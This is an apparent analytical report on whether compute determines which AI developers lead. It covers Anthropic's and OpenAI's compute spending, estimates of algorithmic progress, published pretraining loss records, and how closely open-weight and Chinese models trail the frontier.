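Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI spent $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, at about fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

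OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending for the first three quarters comes to about $19 billion. If its fourth quarter only matches its third, it will have spent roughly $29 billion over the year, less than 60% of OpenAI's total.

Anthropic's models caught up with OpenAI's before its spending did. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors in a letter that its compute capacity was an advantage over Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). By September, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index. The two companies tied on the ECI at 169 in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. The ECI frontier rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2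 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because OpenAI had only about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, that ratio equals less than two months of growth, or about two ECI points. If both companies put the same fraction of their compute into building models, Anthropic would have needed methods 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match it, and about 3.5 times as efficient to lead by five points.

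The companies with the most compute probably don't have the best models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve its users, who number around a billion, and the other half for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training. If its share was 60–70%, Anthropic had 0.7–0.8 million H100-equivalents for building models, compared with nearly 0.9 million at OpenAI. Much of the apparent gap in total compute may therefore have come from the difference in how many users they serve.

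Anthropic reserved less computing capacity than some of its competitors and has paid higher prices for compute as a result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted by taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Demand then outran supply, and Anthropic bought $5bn of short-term compute in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567m, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These purchases seem to have made up about half of its compute spending that quarter. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its spending therefore overstates how quickly it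 is gaining on OpenAI in computing power.

### Google, SpaceX and Meta

Google ranked lower than its compute would predict. It had about as much compute as OpenAI and a comparable research budget. In 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Yet in early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh, behind developers including SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies.

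Six weeks later Google was back near the front, though its share of compute can hardly have changed much in that time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 on the ECI in early September, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. By then, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich invests in AI companies, but the November rankings support this description.

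Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and to organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is plausible, because nine ECI points correspond to about a fivefold increase in effective compute if it grows twelvefold a year, and Argon could easily have received five times as much as Google's smaller, cheaper Flash models. But Google didn't say how much of the gain came from compute. In a later interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google also had a large fleet throughout the months when it trailed, so if compute did make the difference, Google may have changed how much of that fleet it used for one model.

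SpaceXAI used the least compute of the five developers, so its total would predict a weaker model. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026). SpaceX does run the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but OpenAI and Anthropic used more compute in total, spread over many data centres.

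SpaceXAI's training runs fit the pattern less well, since Grok 3's was far larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and Grok 4's was larger still. The company evidently used a larger share of a smaller fleet for its final runs, but didn't gain a lasting lead. It now rents much of the fleet to competitors. In October 2026, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business.

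At the end of 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, one of the largest in the world. It trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its biggest disclosed model of 2025, on only 32,000 of them and never released it. Meta then hired heavily and promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute". Its frontier compute quadrupled during 2025, and by September 2026 it ranked third. This recovery is consistent with compute having a strong effect, but Meta's staff and organisation changed at the same time, and outsiders can't separate these effects.

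### A minimum, an order or a proportion?

Among the five developers with usable estimates, the rank correlation between compute at the end of 2025 and the September 2026 ranking is 0.2, where 0 would mean no relation. With Google third in November, and Meta and SpaceXAI assumed to follow in that order, it is 0.7. Both correlations were calculated for this report, and the data are too limited to make them strong evidence about compute. Google's return changed the correlation from almost none to fairly strong within eleven weeks, and five developers placed in random order would reach 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. If Google had more compute than OpenAI, the two correlations fall to −0.1 and 0.6.

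A proportional relation is even harder to test, because the five companies have too similar amounts of compute. OpenAI had 2.7 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the least. By the formula above, that difference is worth a lead of about five months, or six ECI points. The other three should be less than three months behind OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but no model since has led for much longer than three months. Delaying a release by three months can therefore reverse the order that compute would predict.

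There is better evidence that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI chose its five developers for their compute, not for the quality of their models, yet all five ranked in the top seven in September. The smallest fleet among them grew from about 0.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 0.6 million a year later. If a company needs a fleet that size to stay in this group, the minimum tripled in a year. The rankings of Moonshot and Z.AI, the Chinese developers that placed above Google, suggest that a company can get fairly close to the frontier with less compute, but they don't show that it can take the lead.

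Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies routinely list many risks in a prospectus, but few back up a risk factor with commitments this large. The prospectus also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of Anthropic's compute and also compete with it, could put their own needs first.

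Microsoft and Amazon show that access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model. Either could reserve as many chips for its own models as Anthropic has, but it would lose considerable rental income. Neither made the top seven with whatever chips it has reserved so far.

### Good models also buy compute

Better models also help companies get more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. Anthropic has moved through this loop very quickly. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, passed OpenAI's in 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. You and Bye suggest that growth accelerated when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The rush for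 short-term compute followed in the spring and summer of 2026.

In this case, the good model came before much of the compute. Someone comparing developers at the end of 2026 might find Anthropic near the top in both compute and model quality, and attribute its success to chips that the success had paid for. SpaceX's rentals also bring compute shares into line with model quality, because they move compute from a developer with weaker models to two with stronger ones.

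AI companies don't pay for all of their compute with past revenue. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study of building far beyond current profits. Investors and suppliers are betting on future models, so a reputation for good models can also help a company get compute.

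The delay between buying chips and releasing a model also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation. Training a large model then takes months (three to five and a half for GPT-4.5), and testing adds more time. A model released in November 2026 therefore depends mostly on chips bought in the first half of the year or earlier. Earlier compute figures still don't support the idea that compute determines rank, because Anthropic had even less compute relative to OpenAI then, with 54% as much at the end of 2024 and 68% at the end of 2025.

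### Will two companies hold most of the compute?

If the loop continues, compute could become much more concentrated. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres to investors and the industry, so it gains from interest in the AI build-out.

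Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so he expects that half to outperform everything installed before it. These figures don't quite give the two companies a majority, because if they start with less than half of the total and take half of each year's additions, their share will approach half but never pass it. For the forecast of a majority to come true, they would have to take well over half of the capacity added in 2028.

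Other projections are slower. Epoch AI estimated that the pair had 15–20% of working compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, so their share would pass half in 2029, after a little over three years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the largest two or three developers would each have 15–20% by the end of 2027, or 30–40% for the top two combined.

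All these forecasts extrapolate from a period when the leading companies could grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

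## How much progress comes from better algorithms and data?

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year. In 2025 and 2026, they probably improved the best models more than larger training runs did. Compute still matters because some improvements help only in large runs, and developers use a lot of it to find and test new methods.

### Measuring an efficiency gain

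An efficiency gain is the compute an old method needs to reach some score, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same score. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to calculate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their own efficiency figures this way.

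The estimate of how much compute the old method would need is the weak point. Companies have little reason to use 10^26 FLOP on outdated methods, so the figure comes from extending a curve fitted to smaller runs. If the old method could never reach the score at a realistic scale, the ratio becomes too large to mean much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image classification, but warned that this might greatly understate progress because the figure leaves out the work of making a capability possible in the first place.

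Mixture-of-experts models save compute by using only a small share of their parameters for each token. A small router sends the token to a few of many sub-networks, so training DeepSeek V3 took about an eighteenth of the FLOP that an ordinary model of the same total size would need. The efficiency gain is less than 18-fold if that ordinary model would score higher. To measure the gain, researchers would train ordinary models of several sizes on the same text and find the one that scores the same as DeepSeek V3. If that model had 150 billion parameters, the gain would be about fourfold, because DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion per token.

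Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gain from a bigger change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so the gain was about four times as large in the larger run.

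### Why better data counts as a better algorithm

Training compute measures how many operations a run performs, so a run on carefully chosen text uses as many FLOP as a run on the same amount of low-quality text. If the chosen text produces a better model, the difference shows up as higher efficiency, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain.

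Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public text dataset. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

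OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough upvotes on Reddit. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to select text that improves a model's performance. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better text without changing its model.

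The gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most estimates of progress at the frontier. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that other models write), and its training runs were far smaller than those at the frontier.

Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less in large models. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. If they are right, careful filtering helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

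Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also inflates efficiency figures when they leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold.

Developers can buy much of the data they want. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. A supplier can sell similar material to several developers, so purchased data gives only a limited advantage over a rival with the same budget.

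Usage records are harder to get. A developer can learn from conversations and coding sessions what people ask for, which answers they accept and where its model fails. Rivals can't buy these records on the open market, and a developer can collect its own only if it has users and the compute to serve them. Some of this data advantage may therefore come from compute.

Developers also build their own reinforcement learning environments, each containing tasks and an automatic way to score the model's attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Good environments are difficult to build because a scoring mistake rewards the wrong behaviour, which intensive training then strengthens. Rivals can't see these environments, even though they can see the finished model.

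None of the estimates below measures what these private data are worth. If exclusive data made one developer three times as efficient as a rival with equal compute, its lead under the lag formula would be about five months, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The lead would last only as long as the developer kept its data advantage.

### Why the estimates disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of a little under threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker arrived at a similar rate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for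 models that catch up with a level others have already reached. Most of the ranges below come from Epoch AI's survey of the estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23× | Not given | Pretraining methods, at 10^23 FLOP |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Mostly pretraining |
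| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 |

Differences in the rate of progress compound quickly. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, matching it in two years would take about 10^25 FLOP. If it fell sixtyfold a year, matching it would take less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which many universities and small companies could afford.

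The estimates disagree partly because the 2024 paper stops before reasoning models, while the MIRI analysis includes the gains from reinforcement learning. The studies also rely on few models, often with uncertain compute figures, and comparing just two models can produce an absurd rate of progress. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold drop continued every month for a year, efficiency would rise about 240-million-fold.

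Statistical models don't rely on single pairs, but they need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's models assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill argued that this could bias the result either way, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower. Other calculations from Ho and colleagues' own data gave about 10× and 20×. Training for benchmarks adds to the problem because it raises scores faster than general ability.

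The 60-fold figure depends on what counts as catching up. MIRI looked at successive models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of the same quality looked like a breakthrough. The reply was that compute requirements also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at capability levels that didn't involve those models.

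That reply supports a fast rate of catching up, though not a 60-fold one. The objection still matters for comparisons between leaders. If an inefficient developer reaches some level first, the next one can match it with far less compute without inventing anything new. The 60-fold figure then measures both how wasteful the first model was and how much methods have improved. A rate between three- and tenfold a year seems most reasonable for progress at the frontier, but the evidence is too poor to rule out other rates.

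### Improvements that need scale

The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grew with training compute. Between the two measurements above, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose about fourfold, so the gain scaled roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. If that pattern holds, a developer with ten times as much compute would get an efficiency gain 2.6 times as large from the same published idea.

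Gundlach and colleagues extended such curves to 10^23 FLOP, where the combined gain from the modern methods they studied is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers had followed the Kaplan rule, which favoured bigger models, until the "Chinchilla" research showed in 2022 that they should use more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also singles out these two changes. The other improvements mostly helped by a similar factor at every scale and added little to the total.

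If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs got bigger, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms gave developers at the compute frontier a gain of tens of thousands of times, while developers who stayed small gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

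*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version with the equation

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Let A be 10 for everyone. A developer with T = 10 gets a capability of 100, while one with T = 2 gets 4. A fivefold difference in compute becomes a 25-fold difference in the result. If researchers then raise A to 20, neither developer benefits until it has more compute. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but the example shows how both can know the same methods and only one can use them fully.

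Scale dependence also makes a lead last longer. By the earlier formula, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute lags by 6.7 months if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples. If that tripling came entirely from old methods working better in bigger runs, the follower would reach the leader's present level only when its own compute had grown fourfold, which takes a year. If everyone's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the lag would be about 18 months. These are new calculations for the worst case, and the true lag should be shorter because some improvements help at any scale.

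The evidence that algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale is limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments using 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude. They didn't test post-training, and they took their figure for better data from earlier research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the slope of the scaling curve and found them negligible, though it used scattered data on published models instead of controlled experiments.

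*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they may have looked for methods that suit large runs. If a limit on compute constrained them, they would have reason to look for other kinds of methods, and past experience may be weak evidence of how many of those exist.

Patel and Han argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all, which fits the idea of scale dependence. As models grew, training became unstable and chips ran short of memory. Methods such as mixtures of experts and better normalisation reduced these problems, but a developer that never trains at that scale needs them less. Better methods and more compute are partly complements, so any split of progress between them depends on which one gets credit for their combined effect.

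### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but wanted a common measure on which developers could base safety standards. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. The table gives figures from both companies, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (AECI), as 机器之心 reported them. The release date for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's announcement, because the 机器之心 article misdates it to September. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

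| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
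| Anthropic internal model | Unreleased (Nov 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then hardly changed for almost three years, except with GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

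Cotra and Denain of METR calculated with a colleague that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. METR considers four to ten times plausible, but its measures of capability show no similar acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

OpenAI may have been catching up on delayed work. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate METR found and a quarter of the recent rate.

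Anthropic's record supports this explanation. Its models' loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between April and November 2026 it fell at a yearly rate of 0.022 for released models, or 0.043 if the best internal model is included. That is a speedup by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, so a sevenfold acceleration looks peculiar to OpenAI. Measurement may also be a problem, because OpenAI used a small sample of text and, after GPT-4, changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

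More chips, cleaner text and better model designs all lower pretraining loss, so even an accurate loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Separating these effects would require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish each model's training compute alongside its loss.

### Kaplan's statement on compute

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one training run.

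The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. But "most" is vague, and a reply in the same thread notes that the statement allows for the Fable and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have exceeded the limit. Anthropic's best model may therefore still be its largest, although Fable 5.2 scores only two AECI points above Opus 5.5, which has a smaller base model.

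For the models that did stay below the limit of 10^26 FLOP, growth in training compute could explain less than a third of the gain in capability over two years, by a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, used more than 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model below the limit used at most about six times as much. At the slope Ho and colleagues found, ten times the compute adds about ten ECI points and six times adds about eight, while the frontier rises by about 28 points in two years.

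Epoch AI may have overestimated the older model's compute, as Anthropic says outsiders generally do. If the true figure was 5 × 10^24, the increase would be twentyfold and worth about 13 points, still less than half. The calculation assumes that the slope Ho and colleagues measured on Meta's models applies to Claude.

### Reconciling Kaplan with the regression

Kaplan's statement seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but the two claims cover different periods, which explains much of the conflict. The sample in the Mertens study ended in March 2025, after the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than GPT-4.5 probably did in early 2025. Training compute can't explain much progress when it barely grows, even if it strongly affects a given model's performance.

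The difference in dates doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenAI's loss was already flat during most of the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. Their compute figures also contribute. With more plausible estimates for GPT-4.5, the share of progress due to compute falls from over 100% to between 35% and 89%. At their slope, each tenfold overestimate of the last model's compute wrongly attributes about a third of the total rise to compute instead of better methods. Such errors could explain most of the disagreement, but nobody outside the companies can correct them for closed models.

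Reinforcement learning accounts for another part. o3 scores 22 AECI points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. At ten AECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from scaling alone. Some of o3's advantage comes from the extra computation it does while answering, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The main regression excluded reasoning models like o3, so it missed one of the period's largest improvements in methods.

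Company trends show the effect too. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that the pace of progress on the capabilities index roughly doubled once for OpenAI, in 2024, and once for Anthropic, in late 2025. The proposed explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, adopting a method OpenAI already used changed Anthropic's pace more than a steady increase in chips had. Anthropic's speedup could instead have come from AI's growing help with research.

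Open-weight models give a more direct estimate. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose base models had the same pretraining loss. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. About half of recent progress in open-weight models therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

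When a method helps only at larger scale, the same gain can be credited to both compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer trains with ten times as much compute and adopts a method that has no benefit at the old scale but makes the larger run 2.6 times as efficient. Effective compute rises 26-fold. More compute alone would have given a factor of 10, which is about 70% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But the method would have given nothing without the extra compute, so all of the gain depends on compute. Mertens and colleagues assumed that shared progress helps models of every size equally, so their estimated slope for compute includes some of these joint gains. Scale dependence can't explain progress among models whose training compute stayed about the same, though. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation there.

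Research compute is probably the most important omission. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A final training run requires only a small share of Anthropic's compute. At the end of 2025, the company used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days at 40% of their peak speed.

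A regression on final training compute leaves out nearly everything Anthropic does with its chips. Two developers might use the same compute to train their best models, even though one ran ten times as many experiments as the other to develop them. Total compute could predict which developer has better models, but only if better methods depend on running more experiments.

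## How close do developers with less compute get by following and copying?

Developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute usually match the leaders' benchmark scores within two to ten months. The lag formula from the first section predicts that they would be about 11 months behind without copying, so copying seems to make up for part of the compute gap. However, followers do worse on tests they can't prepare for, and they can't copy a model that its developer keeps private.

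### Measuring the lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which their developers offer only as a service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The gap at release had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

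A model's lag keeps growing after its release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although it still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some open-weight models come from developers with a lot of compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. Amazon owns a huge number of chips, yet Ergo had the longest lag of the five. Chinese developers are a better test of how close a developer can get with less compute, because they have much less of it and make many of the strongest open-weight models.

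According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the frontier on the ECI by an average of four months, or eight points, in the first five months of 2026. Four months is how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The followers would need longer to reach the leaders' current level, roughly seven months at the frontier's average pace of about 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* calls the four-month gap backward-looking and the seven-month gap forward-looking. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because calculating a forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

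The measured lag depends even more on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2026, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was also about seven months on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

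*How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each one, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models, because people design a benchmark to separate the models of their time and it is of little use once developers have mastered it. The SemiAnalysis team therefore divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each. In their account, the gap repeatedly widens when a frontier developer jumps ahead with a new approach and narrows as others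 work out what it did. Open-weight models took half as long in each successive era to match that era's first closed model.

The objection is good against a fixed list of tests but weaker against the ECI, which links old and new models through overlapping benchmarks. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on. The halving describes how fast followers reach a fixed target, and by then the leader has usually released something better.

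### What a tenfold gap would predict

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The lag formula gives 11 months for a tenfold gap, or 7.5 to 13 months at other growth rates.

The last column of the table applies the formula in reverse to show how large a gap in effective compute would produce each observed lag if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. These ratios are new calculations, not published findings. One row uses an evaluation by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

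| Source | Follower | Tests | Lag | Equivalent compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026 | Progress Index | 64 days | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, Jan–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months | 2.3× |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 2.5–3.0× |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, Dec 2026 | Progress Index | 175 days | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, Oct 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3.5–4.3× |
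| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some non-public | 8 months | 5.2× |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 5.2–7.9× |

Every ratio is below ten, so if the Chinese developers had a tenth of the leaders' compute, something made up for a factor of about 1.3 to 6.5. That factor depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If effective compute grew fortyfold a year, an eight-month lag would correspond to a twelvefold gap, and copying wouldn't be needed to explain the lag.

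Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 allow a more direct comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. Under the formula, that difference implies a lag of nearly a year, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

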